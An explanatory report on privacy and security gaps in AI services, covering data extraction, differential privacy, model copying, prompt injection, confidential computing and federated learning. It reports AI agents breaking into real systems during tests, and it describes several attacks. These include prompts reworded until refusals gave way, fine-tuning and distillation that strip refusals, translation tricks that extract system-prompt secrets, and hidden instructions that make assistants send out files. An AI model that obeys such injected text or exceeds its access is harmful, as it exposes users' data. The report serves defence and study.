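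Models trained once on enormous datasets leak much less. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks. They measured how often the attack ranked a random training text above a random unseen one, where guessing would score 50 percent. Under normal training conditions, the attack scored below 70 percent on every model, up to the largest at about a billion parameters. When they trained one small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 62 to 74 percent. Hospitals with a few hundred scans would train on them many times, so their model is closer to the case that leaks more.

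### Getting a model to recite its training text

A model that generates text can also repeat parts of its training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If it did, they kept asking for more. Two of the models initially refused, so the researchers sent garbled variations of the instruction until one worked. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got these results:

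| Model | Variations needed | Share of the book recovered almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in part, whereas a patient's record might appear once.

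Private details can still leak. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header to the open model GPT-J-6B. On average over three runs, the replies included 374 different email addresses from Enron's emails, which were in the training data. An ordinary attacker couldn't check the addresses against those emails as the researchers could, and models readily invent plausible ones. But Ilić and colleagues point out that membership inference could help identify the real addresses.

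Training a model to refuse requests for memorised text does not remove that text from the model. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 all decline to recite long passages of copyrighted books when asked directly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) extracted memorised text from all three by fine-tuning them, which providers let customers do.

The hospitals' model returns only a short diagnosis, so it cannot reproduce a scan. If the hospitals trained a chatbot on their patient notes, it could reproduce parts of those notes in its answers.

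### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy is the technique aimed at an adversary who studies a model's answers. It adds randomness to training so that the resulting model would be almost as likely without any one person's record. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

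Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The guarantee for neural networks is usually slightly weaker, with a tiny term, δ, added to the right-hand side.

The definition limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an insurer thinks it equally likely that a patient's record was or was not in the data, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the insurer multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities after studying the model. That ratio is at most e^ε, so the odds become at most e^ε to 1, and

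certainty ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is lower if the insurer starts out thinking that membership is unlikely:

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy still allows an attacker to become nearly certain whether a person's record is in the dataset. This limit holds even for an attacker who knows every other record, and real attackers usually learn much less than it allows. A hospital that uses ε = 8 is therefore relying mostly on the weakness of current attacks.

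The same inequality caps an attack's detection rate at e^ε times its false-positive rate. At ε = 1, an attack with a 1 percent false-positive rate can find at most 2.7 percent of the training records. The 66.3 percent that Ilić and colleagues achieved would require an ε of at least about 4.2.

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy changes each training step:

1. The software computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
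2. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, so that no record can shift the total by more than that.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise large enough to hide a shift of that size.
4. It updates the model and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, from which it calculates ε.

The hospitals have to decide what counts as one record. If they apply the guarantee to single scans at ε = 1, a patient with five scans has a weaker guarantee of ε = 5, and the insurer's certainty could reach 99.3 percent instead of 73 percent.

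Noise makes the model less accurate, especially with few records, because hiding any one record takes the same amount of noise whether there are 400 or 400 million. De and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that an image classifier trained from scratch at ε = 8 was right 81.4 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Training without noise exceeds 95 percent. The loss was much smaller when they started from a model already trained on other images. Such a model scored 86.7 percent at ε = 8 on the harder ImageNet collection, 4.3 points below the best model trained without noise at the time. The hospitals should therefore start from a public image model and use the noisy training only for their own scans.

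Language models also lose much of their usefulness when trained with differential privacy. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch at ε = 2, and said it was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many sequences.

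Other deployed systems use larger values of ε. Apple has published values between 2 and 8, depending on the feature, for the usage data it collects from phones, and a phone can contribute again the next day. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data. At that value, the formula sets practically no limit on how certain an attacker can become. An organisation that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε and what counts as one record tells its users very little about how well their data is protected.

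### Copying a model through its answers

Differential privacy protects the training records but does not stop a customer from copying the model. The copier sends many inputs, collects the answers, and trains another model to give the same ones. A dishonest clinic can do this without ever seeing the hospitals' weights. (Some forms of encrypted inference make copying easier by showing the clinic the output of every layer.)

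In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied Meditron-7B, an open medical language model, as if they could see only its answers. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune Llama-3 8B with LoRA. The attack cost about $12. They report that the copy closely matched the original on ordinary medical questions, though some of that ability may have come from Llama-3.

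The original model's refusals did not carry over to the copy, which gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 66 percent for Meditron and 46 percent for Llama-3 before fine-tuning. A copied medical model could therefore endanger patients as well as cost its owner money.

A provider will have trouble spotting someone who is copying its model. *Caliber* (2026) assumes an attacker with an ordinary subscription and notes that copying can look just like heavy legitimate use. A clinic that sends 100 scans a day would collect 25,000 answers in about eight months of normal use.

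Providers can also alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training, or hide a signal in them that would later identify a copy. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences under matched conditions and found that their effectiveness varied by attack. An attacker can paraphrase the answers to weaken a hidden signal, but this can also make the copy worse. A limit on queries and a contract that forbids copying would probably help the hospitals more than any one technical defence. The hospitals could also return only the diagnosis, since a list of probabilities gives a copier more to train on.

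### Secrets in a model's instructions

Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that precedes each conversation. Some developers put passwords or other secrets in this prompt and tell the model not to reveal them.

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) set out to test whether 363 models would reveal secrets in their system prompts. The models were available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The researchers put a random 16-character code in each system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code through conversation. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The researchers could not test the remaining 17.

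More than half of the successful attempts used another language, most often French, for example by asking for a translation. The researchers tried translation first and stopped testing each model once it revealed its code, so this doesn't show that French is especially effective. The experiment also shows only whether a model revealed its code at least once, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number than a meaningless code.

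In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 of them revealed their system prompts. About half of those 1,064 had instructions not to reveal them. In 1.6 percent of the leaks, or about 17 applications, the prompt contained access secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords for programs. One travel planner exposed the key to its mapping service. Anyone who finds such a key can use the service as if they were the developer.

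Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts. Running the model in a trusted execution environment would not protect them, because they leak through answers the user is entitled to receive.

### Stolen logins and flawed applications

An attacker who uses someone else's login gets past disk encryption and can also gain access to a restricted AI model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for general release. According to The Slop News, which cites Bloomberg, members of an online group got in the same day by guessing the model's address from the format Anthropic had used for other models and logging in with a contractor's credentials. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its own systems were compromised.

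Attackers don't need a stolen password to get into some applications. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Capacity quotes the company as saying that the models used basic techniques, "such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints". An unauthenticated endpoint is an address where a program answers requests from anyone.

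The flaw can also be on the user's own computer, where data has to be readable. The security company Koi found that three official extensions for Anthropic's Claude desktop application could be made to run an attacker's commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that the extensions had full access to the computer, including saved passwords, and that Anthropic has fixed them. An attacker could steal a clinic's scans this way even if the clinic encrypts them on the way to the hospitals' server.

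### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI assistant will read. Language models receive their owner's instructions and outside documents as one stream of text, so they can follow instructions in a document as if they came from the owner. Suppose a clinic gives an assistant access to its patient files and its email. An attacker sends the clinic a referral letter with a line in white type that tells the assistant to email the files to an outside address. If the assistant follows that instruction, it uses its own login to get the files, so the attacker doesn't need one.

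The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a version of this on Claude in 2025. Claude could run code in an isolated environment that could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* explains that Rehberger's hidden instructions made Claude save a user's private data to a file and upload it to Rehberger's Anthropic account. The restriction did not stop the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic at first closed the report as out of scope, then said this had been a mistake.

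An earlier attack on Slack AI, an assistant for the workplace messaging service Slack, shows how an attacker can obtain data they can't access directly. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes a demonstration from August 2024 in which an employee posts instructions in a public channel. When a colleague later asks the assistant for a password-like key stored in a private channel, the assistant follows those instructions and returns a link containing the key. If the colleague clicks the link, the key is sent to the attacker.

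Confidential computing would not detect either attack, because the approved program is still the one running. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because the assistant would encrypt the stolen file for the attacker as it would for anyone else.

More effective defences limit what the assistant can do, whatever it reads. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic let Claude connect only to the user's own account. A clinic could let its assistant read patient files but require a person to approve every outgoing message.

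### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days without success before its agents found a way in within 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software made by other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages.

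Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The company said the intruders did not reach its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. According to Inc. Russia, summarising reporting by The Washington Post, Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have a reason to defend their version, since Cathedral sells security services to the US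 government and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and said that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

None of the three techniques would have kept Cathedral's agents out:

- **Encryption.** Disk encryption and TLS don't help once an intruder is inside the application. End-to-end encryption might have protected some messages, but only if the compromised software had no access to the keys. Homomorphic encryption is no use for a salary table that staff need to read.
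- **Confidential computing.** It could have hidden the data from the software suppliers' cloud operators, but not from an intruder who exploits a flaw in the program itself.
- **Federated learning.** The agents took business records, and nobody was training a model on them.

Confidential computing could have protected Anthropic's model weights if the intruders had reached the storage that holds them. With strict attestation and a key policy that no single administrator can change, an administrator's stolen login would have given them only encrypted files. Salary records and Slack messages need ordinary protections, such as prompt security updates and limits on how much data each outside application can access.

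## What gaps remain when AI services combine encryption with confidential computing?

Some AI services encrypt a prompt on the user's device and decrypt it only inside a trusted execution environment. In principle, nobody else can read the prompt in transit or while the model processes it. Apple and Meta offer such services to the public. Auditors who examined Meta's service before its launch found that messages could have leaked even if the encryption and the chips worked correctly, because of flaws in how the system combined them.

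### Successive stages and layers

Combining protections helps much more if they all cover the same data than if they cover it one after another. Suppose a service uses three protections, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. If they guard successive stages, such as the network, the server's memory and the disk, a failure of any one exposes the data. The risk is

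1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 14.3 percent

If all three are layers around the same data, an attacker has to get through every one, and the risk is

0.05³ = 0.0125 percent

TLS protects data in transit and confidential computing protects it during processing, so a service that relies on both is more likely to be breached than either protection is alone. Layering protections over the same stage takes more work. For example, the hospitals could split each scan into two random shares, and process one on a protected AMD server and the other on a protected Intel server at a different company. An attacker would then have to break into both servers to recover the scan.

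The second figure depends on the failures being independent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that a flaw in some shared component disables all three layers at once, the risk becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ = 1.01 percent

which is about 80 times higher. Protected servers at two rival cloud companies share such a component if AMD made both processors, because an attack like Mior could work on both. Two layers of encryption share one if the same key service holds both keys, or if both use the same supplier's encryption software. Real attackers also look for the weakest protection instead of waiting for a random failure, so these figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting leaks.

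### A request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, which the company introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the service:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards |
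| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the privacy rules, without relying on outside components such as load balancers |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's own staff cannot get around the protections, even during an outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one user's data without attacking the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it |

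A request goes through four steps:

1. The phone asks for a server. It sends a single-use credential, which shows that the request comes from a legitimate user but not which one. Another company relays the message, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
2. Apple's load balancer replies with a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
3. The phone checks that each server has a valid certificate and runs software listed in a public log. It then encrypts the prompt so that only those servers can decrypt it.
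4. A server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so an administrator cannot look at a prompt while fixing a fault. They also generate a new random disk-encryption key at every restart, which makes any data left on the disk from before the restart unreadable.

### What an attacker gains from a few servers

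Apple assumes a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server while it processes a request. To make this harder, the company takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server with a tamper switch. It checks the servers again when they reach the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process.

Non-targetability limits the damage if an attacker succeeds anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Apple has 10,000 servers, an attacker controls 10 of them, and each phone encrypts its prompt to 20 servers chosen at random. The chance that the attacker can decrypt a given prompt is

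1 − (1 − 10/10,000)^20 = 2 percent

The attacker cannot choose whose prompts reach the compromised servers. To target one person by internet address, the attacker would also have to control both Apple's load balancer and the other company's relay. Apple says outsiders can audit the load balancer's choices statistically, so one that kept favouring the same 10 servers should stand out.

This works better against an attacker who wants one particular prompt than against one who collects whatever arrives. With the same numbers, if a user sends 100 prompts, there is about an 86 percent chance that the attacker can decrypt at least one. The credential and the relay hide who sent it, but many prompts contain names or other details that identify the writer.

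The design also depends heavily on Apple, which makes the processors, writes the servers' software and controls the software on the phone. A dishonest Apple could send out a phone update that skips the checks in the third step. Researchers might notice, since they study Apple's updates closely. The public log also makes it hard for Apple to change the server software secretly.

### Moving the service into Google's data centres

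In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's cloud for its most demanding AI tasks. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Users therefore have to trust more companies than before, because Google controls the premises, and Intel, NVIDIA and Google supply hardware that Apple previously designed itself. Apple still controls the software, and its devices send data only to servers running software it has approved.

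Apple uses more than confidential computing to keep Google's administrators out. It counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, publishes them for inspection like the rest of the software, and allows no privileged access to them. Attacks such as TDXRay need a hostile hypervisor, which an operator can't simply install if the phone accepts only servers whose host software Apple has approved.

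Apple takes two other measures against hardware tampering. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google server in the service. If phones refuse servers that are not in the ledger, an attacker who extracts a key from an Intel server bought elsewhere, as in TEE.fail, cannot pass that server off as part of the service. Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for components that an attacker could use to steal user data, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough to forge a report.

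The second signature adds a layer to attestation but does not add protection to the memory itself. An attacker who reads a prompt by tapping the wiring of a genuine, listed server does not have to forge anything. Apple's announcement mentions component imaging and tamper switches for Apple's own servers, but not for the Google servers. The Titan chip offers little reassurance if the adversary is Google, because Google designs the chip and runs the building.

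Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview period in summer 2026 and publish more technical detail later that year.

### A request to WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages between people end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But questions to Meta's AI assistant reached Meta in readable form, as *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a system meant to keep private messages unreadable to Meta when AI handles them, for example to summarise unread ones. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for conversations with its assistant.

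The route resembles Apple's. The phone gets an anonymous credential, connects through another company's relay, and checks an attestation report before it sends anything. The model runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, names the outside companies involved:

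| Company | Role | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly | Relays the connection and distributes the keys for it | The phone's internet address, but not the messages |
| Cloudflare | Keeps a log of approved software | Hashes of the software, but no user data |
| AMD and NVIDIA | Make the chips and vouch for them | No user data, but they could help forge attestation |
| Search engines | Answer web searches for the AI | The search query in plaintext |

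Fastly runs the relay that hides the phone's internet address from Meta. It also distributes the keys, which stops Meta from giving one user a unique key and recognising every request that uses it. Both protections depend on Fastly, so Meta and Fastly could defeat them by colluding. Meta's threat model also excludes collusion with the chip makers.

For some features, the phone uses the relay only while choosing a server. It then sends its encrypted requests directly, which may reveal its IP address to Meta. Meta relies on random selection and retry limits to stop anyone from steering that user to a particular machine.

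Search queries are a larger gap. To get current information, the model can write a query based on the conversation and send it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Someone who asks about a new drug for a rare disease may therefore reveal the disease. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, limits each query to 100 characters, and allows up to five per prompt. Users can see the exact queries and turn searching off.

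Five web search queries can still carry 500 characters, enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. Meta's white paper is inconsistent about whether prompt injection can expose data to outside parties. Meta says at one point that it cannot, because features built on the system share nothing with anyone else, but the section on web search gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries. Meta also keeps the model's system prompt private and logs only a hash of it, so an auditor cannot rule out instructions that put personal details into searches, although users might notice those details in the queries.

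### What Trail of Bits found

Before the launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, describes the most instructive ones:

| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
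|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine loaded some settings after its measurement | Used a setting to load malicious code that copied every message | Strict limits on what the settings can contain |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | Added fake devices that could read protected memory | A new bootloader that checks the tables, so that tampering changes the measurement |
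| The phone accepted the patch level that the firmware reported | Run old, vulnerable firmware that reported a false patch level | A check against AMD's signed certificate |
| Attestation reports contained nothing specific to the connection | Stolen one report with its keys and reused them on a fake server indefinitely | A random number from the phone in every report |
| The phone accepted any genuine AMD processor | Passed off a tampered server elsewhere as one of Meta's | An external log of authorised machines |

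The first weakness shows how a service can leak data even when encryption and confidential computing both work as designed. A Meta insider could have used LD_PRELOAD, a setting that loads extra code whenever a program starts, to add malicious code. AMD's processor would still have signed a correct measurement, because the change came after it was taken. The phone would have verified the signature and encrypted the messages properly, and the malicious code would then have read them inside the protected machine.

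Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partially fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as low-severity or informational, and explained why in the report. Fully reproducible builds remained difficult, which limits outside checks. Trail of Bits also noted that the system did not hide the length of the model's output, which can aid traffic analysis, and that someone could record its traffic and decrypt it later with a quantum computer.

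Trail of Bits attributes these faults to implementation rather than to confidential computing itself, and expects other companies to repeat them. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes another review that Meta had commissioned. Most companies that deploy confidential computing are unlikely to pay for two outside audits, so similar flaws may go unnoticed in their systems.

### Checking one machine and encrypting to another

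Attested TLS combines a TLS connection with an attestation report. The phone needs proof that it is connected to the machine described in the report.

Suppose the phone checks only that the report contains a random number it has just chosen. Slides by Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, show how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The phone connects to the attacker's ordinary server and sends the number 8312.
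2. The attacker connects to a genuine protected machine and passes on 8312.
3. The genuine machine returns a signed report that contains 8312.
4. The attacker forwards the report. The phone finds a valid signature, approved software and its own number, so it encrypts the prompt with the key it shares with the attacker.

A cloud operator could easily arrange the first step. The attacker can also forward the prompt to the genuine machine and return the answer, so the user notices nothing.

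Putting the server's public key in the report as well stops this simple version, because the attacker doesn't have the matching private key. But if that private key leaks, the attacker can use it to complete the TLS connection while the genuine machine supplies a fresh report. This works because the report authenticates the public key but doesn't depend on the secret g^(ab) that the phone and the attacker have just agreed on.

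*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises a formal analysis of seven ways to link a report to a connection during the TLS handshake. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found that all seven methods failed. The message *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) lists Meta's among the affected systems and says Trail of Bits missed the problem because its review did not use formal methods.

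The official vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, names only Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI, and says that an attacker might extract its temporary TLS key. However, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) links the same CVE number to WhatsApp. Cocos AI acknowledged the attack, and another developer, Privasys, abandoned the vulnerable design in September 2026. That month, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Meta's updated design was still vulnerable.

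Meta's white paper of October 2026 does not name the relay attack, but it considers an attacker who steals a server's TLS key and uses it to lure phones to an unprotected machine. To counter this, Meta requires each report to contain a new random number from the phone. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but not from fetching a new one during the connection.

Still, the attack would be hard to carry out against the system Meta describes. Its servers create a new key pair for each connection, so the attacker would have to obtain the private key before the phone's connection attempt timed out. Anyone who can read a protected machine's memory that quickly could probably read the prompt too. Keys can also leak in other ways. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return numbers that are not random enough, and programs that relied on those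 numbers might create keys an attacker could guess. The researchers do not say this happened in any particular service.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake instead. The attacker then shares one secret with the phone and a different one with the genuine machine. If the report has to include a value computed from its connection's secret, the genuine machine's report contains the wrong value and the phone rejects it. Trail of Bits had recommended a similar design when it reviewed Meta's system, but Meta chose to use the random number.

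Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another fix in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Their system attests that the server's contribution to the key exchange, g^b, came from inside the protected machine, and blocks outgoing data until this check succeeds. Existing programs need no changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has the machine prove that it belongs to a trustworthy organisation that can prevent physical attacks. As with accepting only known processors, hospitals would still have to trust the machine's owner.

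### Is this end-to-end encryption?

Neither Apple nor Meta claims that its system works exactly like encrypted messaging. Apple says complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option" because a large model needs unencrypted access to the request. It uses "end-to-end" only for the encryption between the phone and the verified servers. Meta says its system is meant to preserve the same level of privacy, but acknowledges that it uses different technology with different guarantees.

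They argue that the practical result is similar because no employee can look up a conversation, the servers keep no copy, and outsiders can check much of the software. Introducing a legal analysis of Incognito Chat, the Cross-Border Data Forum calls it the "closest functional equivalent" to WhatsApp's encryption between two users and stresses that the protection comes from the system's architecture, not from a contract.

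Critics consider what happens if the company turns hostile or a government pressures it. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes someone coercing Meta into extracting a signing key from one of its servers. The key could be used to forge attestation, and WhatsApp would then encrypt messages to an unprotected computer. Meta's log of authorised machines would not prevent this, because the key would come from a machine in the log.

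Mallory Knodel, Andrés Fábrega and colleagues at New York University and Cornell proposed a stricter test in 2024. They argued that AI features should run on users' own devices where possible. They considered processing elsewhere compatible with end-to-end encryption only if no third party can see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the service uses the content only to fulfil that user's request. Private Processing does not clearly meet the first condition. An attack like Mior exposes the contents of a protected machine without breaking any encryption, and a web search sends part of a conversation out in plaintext.

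A court that orders Meta to hand over messages between two WhatsApp users would get only ciphertext, because Meta has no key. An order for last week's Incognito Chats should produce nothing, because the servers delete them. But a court or government that can force Meta to attack its own servers could obtain future Incognito Chats, because they will exist as plaintext on machines Meta owns. The same attack would not expose ordinary WhatsApp messages, because the servers never decrypt them.

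The critics are right that this is a weaker guarantee, although it is far stronger than an ordinary chatbot provider's promise not to look at users' data. If the hospitals built a similar service, they could tell clinics that the cloud operator cannot read scans without attacking its own hardware or exploiting a flaw in the system, but they should not describe the scans as end-to-end encrypted.

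## What gaps remain when federated learning is combined with the other techniques?

In federated learning, the server can learn too much from the hospitals' updates, and a hospital can send false ones. Developers have tried to close these gaps by running the server in a trusted execution environment (TEE), by encrypting the updates homomorphically, and by making participants prove which training code they ran. Even with all three measures, hospitals A and B can work out C's update by subtracting their own, as long as they can read the shared model.

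### A server that participants can check

When the server runs in a TEE, each hospital checks an attestation report and encrypts its update so that only the attested program can read it. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar system for collecting statistics from phones, in which each phone checks the program's hash, its starting settings and whether the key exchange came from inside the TEE.

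A malicious server can then no longer send hospital C a different model from the others, because the attested program doesn't allow it. The cloud operator can read an update only by breaking the hardware or finding a flaw in the program. The program has access to every update, so it can apply the robust aggregation rules that secure aggregation prevents. It can also add the privacy noise itself, so fake participants can't weaken the noise by leaving out their share.

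The hospitals now have to trust the chip maker. An operator who breaks into the TEE can read each hospital's update, whereas secure aggregation would have revealed only the sum. The hospitals could combine the two so that a hardware attack would still reveal only the sum, but the program could then no longer filter out false updates.

Side channels, such as a program's pattern of memory accesses, also remain. A program that adds up complete updates accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the updates contain. But some systems save bandwidth by sending only the largest changes, and *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* warns that the program's memory accesses can then depend on the data. Three hospitals can avoid this problem because they have enough bandwidth to send complete updates.

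### Restarting the server from an old state

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it restarts. Training can take weeks, so the program regularly encrypts a copy of its state and gives it to the operator to store. The operator can't read or alter the copy but can restart the program from an older one. This is called a rollback, and it can remove the noise that protects an update.

Suppose the program adds noise to every sum, and its saved state fixes the noise for round 50 at 3. The operator also controls some of the participants:

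1. It runs round 50 with one honest participant, whose value is 1, and accomplices who send zeros. The program releases 1 + 3 = 4.
2. It restarts the program from the copy saved before round 50 and repeats the round with accomplices only. The program releases 0 + 3 = 3.
3. It subtracts the second result from the first and gets the honest participant's value, 1.

Drawing new noise after each restart doesn't help. The operator could repeat the first step 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth.

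Saving no state at all is not enough either. Many systems, including Google's for its Gboard keyboard, correlate the noise between rounds so that they can add less overall. An operator could pretend that the TEE had crashed and secretly finish the remaining rounds with its accomplices. The noise in those rounds would reveal something about the noise in earlier ones.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* assumes an attacker who controls the server and a fixed share of the phones, but who cannot break the TEE. It also assumes a trusted registry of the phones' public keys. Its defence is a chain of signed records, one per round, each containing the hash of the one before:

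1. The operator starts the program and gives it the chain.
2. The program sends an attestation report to a group of phones, the auditors, which it picked at random in the previous round.
3. Each auditor checks the report. It refuses to sign if it has already approved a round that starts from the same point in the chain.
4. If enough auditors sign, the program picks the next group and combines the updates.

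After a rollback, the program would need the same auditors to approve the same point twice, and the honest ones would refuse. With 10 million phones, 10 percent of them corrupt, and another 10 percent of auditors dropping out, using 129 auditors per round keeps the chance of a successful rollback during 10,000 rounds of training below about one in 100 million. About one phone in eight would ever have to audit a round. In a version built with Intel SGX, each audit took a download of about 5 kilobytes and a reply of 64 bytes.

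The number of auditors rises quickly when fewer phones are online, because all the corrupt phones could be among those that are. If only half the phones are online, corrupt phones could make up 20 percent of the candidates instead of 10.

The paper leaves side channels out of its threat model and acknowledges that a leaked attestation key would defeat the whole protocol. To make physical attacks harder, it suggests running the TEE in a commercial cloud, where the cloud company controls access to the hardware. This is reasonable for an app developer who rents servers, but it doesn't help the hospitals, whose adversary is the cloud company.

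The hospitals can use a simpler rule, which would be too slow for millions of phones. The program continues only after all three hospitals have signed their approval of the round. A and B then cannot help the operator repeat a round unless C agrees. But a network failure at any one hospital stops the training.

### What outsiders can verify in Google's system

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) set out Google's plan for running federated learning in TEEs. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished system, which now trains language models for Gboard.

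It differs from ordinary federated learning in one important way. Phones no longer train the model and send updates. They upload their training data in encrypted form, and the TEEs do the training:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full training program and the hashes of the software that runs it.
2. The phone checks that the log contains this policy and the software of Google's key service, which also runs in TEEs.
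3. The phone encrypts its data with a key from that service, ties the data to the policy, and uploads it.
4. The key service releases the decryption key only to TEEs that run the software and program named in the policy.
5. The program trains the model and releases it with noise added.

Anyone can read the program, rebuild the software from its source code and check how much noise the training adds. They don't need Google's cooperation or a participating phone. In Google's previous system, outsiders could inspect the software on the phone with some effort, but they could not check the server. Some settings and processing steps remain secret because Google loads them when the program runs, but auditors can check from the published program that these cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

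Auditors have to read the program closely, because a single step without noise can leak someone's data even if every other step adds noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a related Google system that collects usage statistics. Suppose a program sets its noise level from the 83rd-smallest of 100 values, and Alice's value is either 1 or 2. The operator adds 82 fake uploads that contain 1 and 17 that contain 2. The 83rd-smallest value then equals Alice's, so the noise level reveals it. Google's program therefore adds noise to this step as well.

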